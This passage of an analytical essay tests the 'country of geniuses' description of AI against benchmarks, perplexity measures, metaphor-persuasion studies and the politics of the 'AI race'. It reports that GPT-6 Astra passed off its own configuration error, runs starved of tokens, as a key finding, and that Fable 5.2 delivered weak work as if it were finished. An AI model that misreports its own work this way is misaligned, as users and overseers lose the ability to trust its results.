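That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. Still, the best model falls short of one competent freelancer's work in almost three projects out of five. The index is a slightly unfair test of genius, because no single person could do well in all 23 fields, and a Nobel-winning chemist would probably fail most of them. But Amodei's definition covers most relevant fields, so a model that is only a specialist doesn't meet it.

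Hong and colleagues tested models on the work of their own office, Epoch AI. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because they would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index.

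Design is one of the weak fields. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow and still produced a cluttered graphic, while Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes similar trouble with the newer Fable 5.2. He asked it to turn a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into something fun. It first produced a fifteen-week course website with tests, which was accurate but joyless. After Mollick complained, it made a children's game about ringing bells. Each correction took only minutes, but Mollick had to point out the problems. Taste is hard to score automatically, which may be why training has improved it less than mathematical ability.

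### Long tasks without help

METR is a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent "time horizon" as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model would complete half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run.

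GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The following month METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the model's ability. In METR's next update, published by November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that those skills were becoming more difficult to measure. The best models can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but any exact figure for them is doubtful.

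Even the shorter horizons are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take on the tasks could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37. The time a horizon takes to double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

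The time horizons also overstate how well the models would do as workers. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, and the people whose completion times serve as the human baseline knew as little about the project as a new hire would. The models perform substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole.

METR thought Mythos 5 was likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate leading research projects that last several weeks. In its later evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) described a substantial improvement on tasks with verifiable answers, but said the model probably can't fully automate AI research.

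For a longer task, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and designed a service that uses public agendas from 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before the projects go out to bid. Mollick would have been impressed to get such a plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, which he suspects would need a few hours of human work a week.

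### Equipment, speed and teamwork

The fourth property is the least demanding, because a model only has to operate existing equipment through a computer. Mollick had a small keyboard with a knob and a few light-up keys, but there were no public instructions for reprogramming it. Fable 5.2 worked out from the code of the keyboard's two control apps how to light the keys and detect turns of the knob, then wrote six games for it on the first try. A laboratory robot costs more to break, but software controls it too.

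Companies have the hardware for millions of copies, as the earlier count showed. Speed is less clear. Models read and write far faster than people, but METR says agents are typically "several times faster" than humans on the tasks they complete, which is below Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed.

Copies of a model already work separately for huge numbers of customers, and they can also divide up a job. For the Auden course, Fable 5.2 had some agents criticise every word and others compare the claims with the sources, and Mollick's own checks found no major errors. But that was a small team, and OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest that output grows much more slowly than the number of agents.

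### Why human titles mislead

Ability is called "jagged" when it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Jaggedness undermines titles such as "genius", "PhD" and "intern", because a title is useful only if it lets people infer abilities they haven't tested. Such inferences work for people because human abilities usually occur together, as Mitchell pointed out about exams.

Altman introduced GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert in any subject, but it completed only 1.7 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to the comment on Epoch's article. METR's results show that its performance was uneven even within a single field. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of these were software, machine-learning or security tasks,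 and they were of similar length, so a user couldn't have told from a new task's title and length alone which third it belonged to.

Calling the model an "intern" understates its ability, so a manager who accepts that description won't think to try it on a problem that the company's best engineers couldn't solve.

Human geniuses are uneven too. Many great mathematicians would design a bad poster, but they usually know this and turn the job down. GPT-6 Astra treated its own mistake as a discovery, and Fable 5.2 delivered a dull website as if it were finished. Users who can't rely on the model to detect such failures need enough knowledge to detect them themselves, and calling the model a "genius" suggests that they don't need this knowledge.

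Mollick's own label is "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. "Jagged AGI" is more accurate than "genius" because "jagged" implies gaps in ability, but the label doesn't show where those gaps are.

### How early verdicts have held up

Soon after Amodei's January essay, a developer who builds AI systems for companies published a rebuttal on techtrenches.dev, *The Country of Geniuses That Doesn't Exist*. The title is still correct by the check above, but some of the arguments for it have held up much better than others.

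The worst is the description of AI models as "incredibly good smart autocomplete". Nobody would expect autocomplete to settle the invariant subspace problem.

The rebuttal also claimed that AI was reaching a "scaling wall", where huge increases in computing bring tiny gains. This claim had some basis, because OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this period lasted almost three years. But later stages of training made the models far more capable during that time, and pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

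Another argument was that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so nobody can trust it to act alone. Models do vary in this way, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because different answers can each be correct. A mathematician wouldn't write the same proof in the same way twice either, and a proof checker such as Lean could check both versions.

The developer was most convincing about context. Companies run on undocumented software, informal approvals and suppliers who quote two weeks but take six, and someone has to explain all this to the model. METR similarly reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and Epoch found them weakest on open-ended ones. The rebuttal also cited a survey in which none of 16 Anthropic researchers thought that Claude could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of work on supporting tools. METR's view of Mythos 5.2 is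 compatible with that result, but the survey concerned an older model, so it isn't evidence about current ones.

Precise figures can go out of date just as fast. On 8 November 2026, the reader who commented on Epoch's article gave the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index as 2.5 percent. The next day, Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent.

Office work has changed more gradually. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them. By October, Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

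### Perplexity as a yardstick

If titles mislead, one answer is to measure the models directly. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm. For a text of *N* tokens, this is

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*

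where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Assuming natural logarithms, the third converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

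| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Unlike "genius", a percentage score gives lay readers a fixed scale, so they can see how far each model is from the last and whether progress is speeding up. But they can't tell from the score what a model can do. A rise from 40 to 47 percent wouldn't lead them to expect new mathematics, and Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

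Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed perplexity a week later as a way to set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but don't say where the first limit should be. "IQ" is an odd choice for a measure meant to be more exact than a metaphor, because it again compares AI with people and assumes that a system strong in one ability will be strong in others.

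Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models are equally uncertain about a passage, each with a total of 80 on the logarithmic scale. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, they score 0.80 and 0.64, although neither predicts the passage better. Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that has infinite perplexity because it never uses the letter Z. They think auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. They still support a limit on perplexity as one of several measures.

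### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls pretraining loss (the same quantity as log-perplexity) an excellent research tool. But that measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems by getting rewards for good results.

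*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's figures, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.90) but a capability score of only 137. A limit on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

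A lay reader would learn from Kaplan's figures that a model's prediction score and its ability at work can change separately, which no single title or number conveys. The combined capability score is weaker in this respect because it averages over strengths and gaps, much as "genius" does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed more concrete figures, including the share of AI development work that AI does itself. That share is easier to understand than a prediction score, though it reflects what a company has delegated as well as what its models can do.

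### Einstein's problem, starting in 1911

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test that does not use a scale. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal described the idea in October 2026.

The test would show a lay reader whether a model can do the kind of work that made Einstein's name a synonym for genius. It would also require something the mathematical results of 2026 did not, since people had already stated those problems precisely. In 1911 nobody had written down equations to prove or refute, so the model would have to decide what was wrong with the existing theory of gravity, invent a replacement, and find evidence for it. The available evidence included a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which Einstein later used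 to check his theory.

The 1911 cutoff is fairly generous, because the model could begin with one of Einstein's best ideas. He realised in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and in 1911 he published a calculation of how gravity bends light. But the text that survives from before 1912 is a small fraction of what current models train on, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little to learn from. A success would be easier to interpret, provided that the researchers gave no hints and the training data included nothing written after 1911.

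## Whether the comparisons change opinion and policy

Whether a comparison is accurate is a separate question from whether it changes minds. Psychologists have tested how metaphors affect opinion for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI. Their results suggest that a single phrase changes opinions much less than one would expect from the arguments over phrases.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

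The best-known experiment is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

Seventy-four percent of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The rest of the virus group proposed reforms such as better schools. The difference between the groups is about 0.18 on Cohen's *w*, a scale on which 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one.

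Follow-up experiments showed that a single word was enough to change people's answers. Enforcement was favored by 71 percent of those who read "beast" and 54 percent of those who read "virus". The metaphor affected what people wanted to investigate when it came at the start of the report, but not when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. Few students noticed this. Only 3 percent named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, and the great majority named the statistics.

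They also reported that the metaphor moved opinion by 18 to 22 percentage points in two of the experiments, compared with a gap of about 8 points between Republicans and everyone else, but that claim has not held up well.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with the same story and added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The largest experiment had 1,026 participants, who scored from 0 if both their preferred measures were reforms to 2 if both were enforcement. The average score was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version.

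Two of the experiments also measured opinion before people read the story. Reading either version made them favour enforcement more. In the American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. The change therefore came from the subject rather than the metaphor. The same may be true of AI, where a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of powerful AI could alarm readers with or without the "country of geniuses" metaphor.

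In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) blamed the failure on how one of the five possible answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, had been classified. Both teams had counted it as enforcement, but new participants rated it closer to reform. After recoding that answer, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in both teams' combined data, at 34.0 percent for enforcement against 29.6 percent.

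Recoding an answer after a disappointing result is risky, so their new experiment, which left out the disputed answer, is better evidence. In it, 521 people chose between street patrols and education reform. Among those who read about crime as a beast, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read about it as a virus. The effect size (*w*) was 0.09, half the original. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, so party made about three times as much difference as the metaphor.

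A smaller study, *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016), also found the expected difference, among 115 people. However, the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test that excluded everyone who had proposed both kinds of measure equally.

### How large an effect to expect

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 91 studies of political messages, with 34,783 participants in total. Pooling the studies gives a steadier estimate than any one of them. Every study compared a metaphorical message with a plain one, so the original crime experiment, which had no plain version, didn't qualify.

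They measured effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The last column below converts *d* into how many more readers in every hundred would support a policy that half would support anyway, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve.

| Type of message or outcome | Cohen's *d* | Extra supporters per 100 readers |
|---|---|---|
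| All metaphorical messages | 0.11 | 4 |
| Metaphorical words, such as "battle" for an election | 0.04 | 2 |
| A message built around the comparison | 0.22 | 9 |
| The same, on science or education | 0.11 | 4 |

An older meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002), found a correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.14. Both meta-analyses may slightly overstate the effect, because studies with clear effects are easier to publish. In the newer one, *d* was 0.13 for journal articles and 0.05 for dissertations and other work, though that difference could be due to chance.

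A headline containing "country of geniuses" might therefore change the policy views of about two readers in a hundred. An essay that develops the comparison, as Amodei does with his national security adviser, might change the views of four to nine in a hundred. These are guesses based on research into other subjects. The effect could be larger for AI, because people have had less time to form opinions about it than about crime. Brugman and colleagues also counted only the first exposure to a message, whereas an official in Washington may have heard about the "AI race" every week for years.

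They found a larger effect on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10), and no reliable effect on what people intended to do. Views about how capable AI is, or how soon it will arrive, are beliefs, so a scale comparison could make people think AI is much more powerful and barely change which laws they want.

### The metaphors Americans choose

The evidence on AI itself is mostly about the metaphors people already use. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which about a thousand Americans a month completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". The survey ran for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024 and produced 11,790 usable answers, which the researchers sorted into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand.

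The largest groups compared AI to a tool or a brain (10 percent each), a search engine (9 percent), and an assistant or a robot (8 percent each). About 1 percent compared it to a god, and 57 people called it a thief. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and the metaphors' average warmth rose by 41 percent, while the competence they implied fell by 8 percent. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common.

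Few of these answers are about scale, partly because respondents were asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*, which invites them to describe a mechanism rather than an effect on the world. The survey also ended two months before Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", so his phrase couldn't have influenced the answers.

The metaphors people used were correlated with their trust in AI. Together, age, sex, ethnicity, the date and frequency of AI use explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised this to about 15 percent, and adding the warmth, competence and human-likeness of each answer raised it to 21 percent. For willingness to adopt AI, these additions raised the explained variation from 10 to 18 percent. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

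Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't show whether people's metaphors affect their trust in AI or the reverse. Someone who already distrusts AI will more readily call it a thief. People also wrote their metaphor just before answering the questions about trust, which may have influenced their answers. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, so human-like metaphors don't always go with trust.

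### Testing descriptions of AI directly

No published experiment seems to have tested how "country of geniuses" or the Manhattan Project comparison affects readers. A test would need about 1,300 participants in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect size (*d*) of 0.11, and nearly 10,000 in each group to detect the 0.04 typical of single words.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a method that could test whether these comparisons change opinion. Participants answer questions about AI, read a packet of articles and answer again. Four of the packets describe one of two kinds of AI system, in either human-like or plain language. A fifth, called "Doomsday", contains articles about severe risks to society and is included to check that a single reading session can change people's views at all. If it can't, finding that wording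 made no difference would be weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. The same method could compare the phrase "country of geniuses" with a plain list of Amodei's six properties.

Speakers usually use frightening comparisons to make people more cautious, but this may not work. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who thought AI was beneficial supported these uses more, but so, in general, did people who thought it was risky, which the researchers had not expected. This may be because people who consider AI powerful, for good or ill, want their own side to have it. The survey didn't vary how it described AI, so it can't show that a comparison with nuclear weapons would increase support, but it does give a reason not to assume that such a comparison would make people more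 cautious.

### How the "AI race" reached Washington

Opinion surveys also miss the few hundred officials and advisers who matter most for policy. The "AI race" with China is the best-documented case of a phrase that reached them, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces its history. Speakers often pair the phrase with a scale comparison, such as the space race or the Manhattan Project, though it isn't one itself.

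In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A sponsored article by the US defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause the United States to fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared and called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them.

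The account is strongest on the link between the last two steps. According to WIRED reporting cited by Transformer, a few people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office did the main work on the controls. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission, so the recommendation and the decision came from the same small group.

| Evidence | What it supports |
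|---|---|
| The commission calls for export controls in 2021, and people close to it work on them in 2022 | Influence, through people who took office |
| Axios reports in January 2025 that every background talk with Biden's top officials came back to China | Influence on how officials reasoned |
| The Pentagon's request for AI money grows from about $800 million to $1.8 billion in three years, while contractors warn about China | Only that the two happened together |
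| OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times | Repetition |
| Scale AI's chief executive buys a full-page newspaper advertisement saying America "Must Win the AI War" | Repetition |

Even the first two rows show the influence of a belief about China more than the influence of a phrase. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 controls mainly by citing China's military use of advanced chips, and an official could support the controls for that reason without thinking in terms of a race.

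The Trump administration still spoke of a race but reversed much of Biden's strategy, which is a good reason to doubt that the phrase determined the policy. Biden's advisers had worried that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage, so they tried to deny China the chips needed to build it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said instead that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and argued that it was better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. The phrase probably helped to make AI a priority in Washington, but policymakers chose what to do about it based on other beliefs.

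People also use the race metaphor to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contends that this argument limits what legislators attempt at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The quotation doesn't show whether the argument changed any votes.

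California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, shows how hard it is to tell whether such comparisons change policy. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as the campaign wanted, but his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were.

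In one case, the Manhattan Project comparison seems to have failed to persuade officials. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while seeking billions of dollars in public funding for OpenAI. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI instead raised billions from Microsoft and other investors. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended an American programme of the same name, but Congress hasn't funded one.

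Chinese planners tend to prefer a different comparison. The country's main economic planning body has likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. If these documents reflect what the government is doing, the two countries use different comparisons partly because they are pursuing different goals. Published plans aren't conclusive, though, since the original Manhattan Project didn't appear in any either. Transformer has better evidence in the fact that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. A state programme to build AGI would need to do that, and it would be hard to hide.

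The phrase may also make a race more likely. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI plan, about the United States being in a race for "global dominance", had made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's account, but the effect is plausible, because each government can quote the other's rhetoric as a reason to hurry.

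### Who benefits

Many critics suspect that company heads use grand comparisons because they are profitable. The critics disagree about how the profit arises.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in a 2025 report that the promise of AGI has become "the argument to end all arguments". If a technology is about to cure cancer, objections to its electricity use or its treatment of workers look petty. In the institute's view, the companies talk about enormous capability in order to attract investment and public support and to avoid rules.

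David Sacks made almost the opposite accusation in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, for instance by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. The following month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate openly available models out of existence. He was responding to a report about a cyberattack, but anyone who shares his suspicion can easily extend it to the "country of geniuses" analogy.

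The two accusations could be true of different companies, but both are less likely to be true of the same company, because it would have to want strict rules and no rules at once. The race story fits the AI Now version better, since companies have mostly used it to ask for money, power plants and fewer restrictions. OpenAI's submission cites China as a reason to build data centres faster, have the government buy more AI and relax copyright limits on training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund shortly after he published *Situational Awareness*. According to Transformer, the fund now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

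Defenders reply that the same speakers ask for limits on their own companies. Amodei wants compulsory testing of the most advanced models, which would include Anthropic's, and Altman and Brockman have proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Defenders argue that a company that only wanted to raise its share price would have little reason to ask for outside inspection.

The strength of this reply depends on whom each policy would burden. Export controls, which Amodei also supports, restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors and Nvidia's sales, so his support is weak evidence of self-restraint. Altman and Brockman haven't said where the first limit should be, so their proposal places no burden on OpenAI yet. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety and transparency, is better evidence. The law's heaviest duties fall on companies that develop the most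 powerful models and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. That includes Anthropic and leaves out the start-ups Sacks said he was worried about, although a large company can still afford the paperwork more easily than a slightly smaller one.

### Why motive doesn't settle accuracy

A strong motive for making a claim can make the claim uninformative, but it doesn't make it false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China has a secret AGI programme, and then hears a company head say that it does. If the company head would say so whether or not it was true, the statement is not evidence and the listener should stay at 30 percent. If the company head is twice as likely to say it when it is true, the listener's estimate should rise to 46 percent. The estimate shouldn't fall in either case.

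The critics have interests too. LeCun's employer released open models, and Sacks had invested in several technology companies, including Meta and xAI. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organisations in Transformer's story about export controls, as the story discloses. Almost everyone in this argument has an interest in it, and that alone doesn't make them wrong.

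A speaker's motive matters most when outsiders can't check the claim. Nobody has to trust Anthropic about the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer can verify the proof, and anyone can compare the companies' published spending with the cost of the Manhattan Project. Amodei's forecast that a country of geniuses could exist by about 2027 is harder to check, because it relies partly on what he has seen inside his own company. Listeners have good reason to discount his confidence in that forecast, at least until Anthropic publishes results that others can test.
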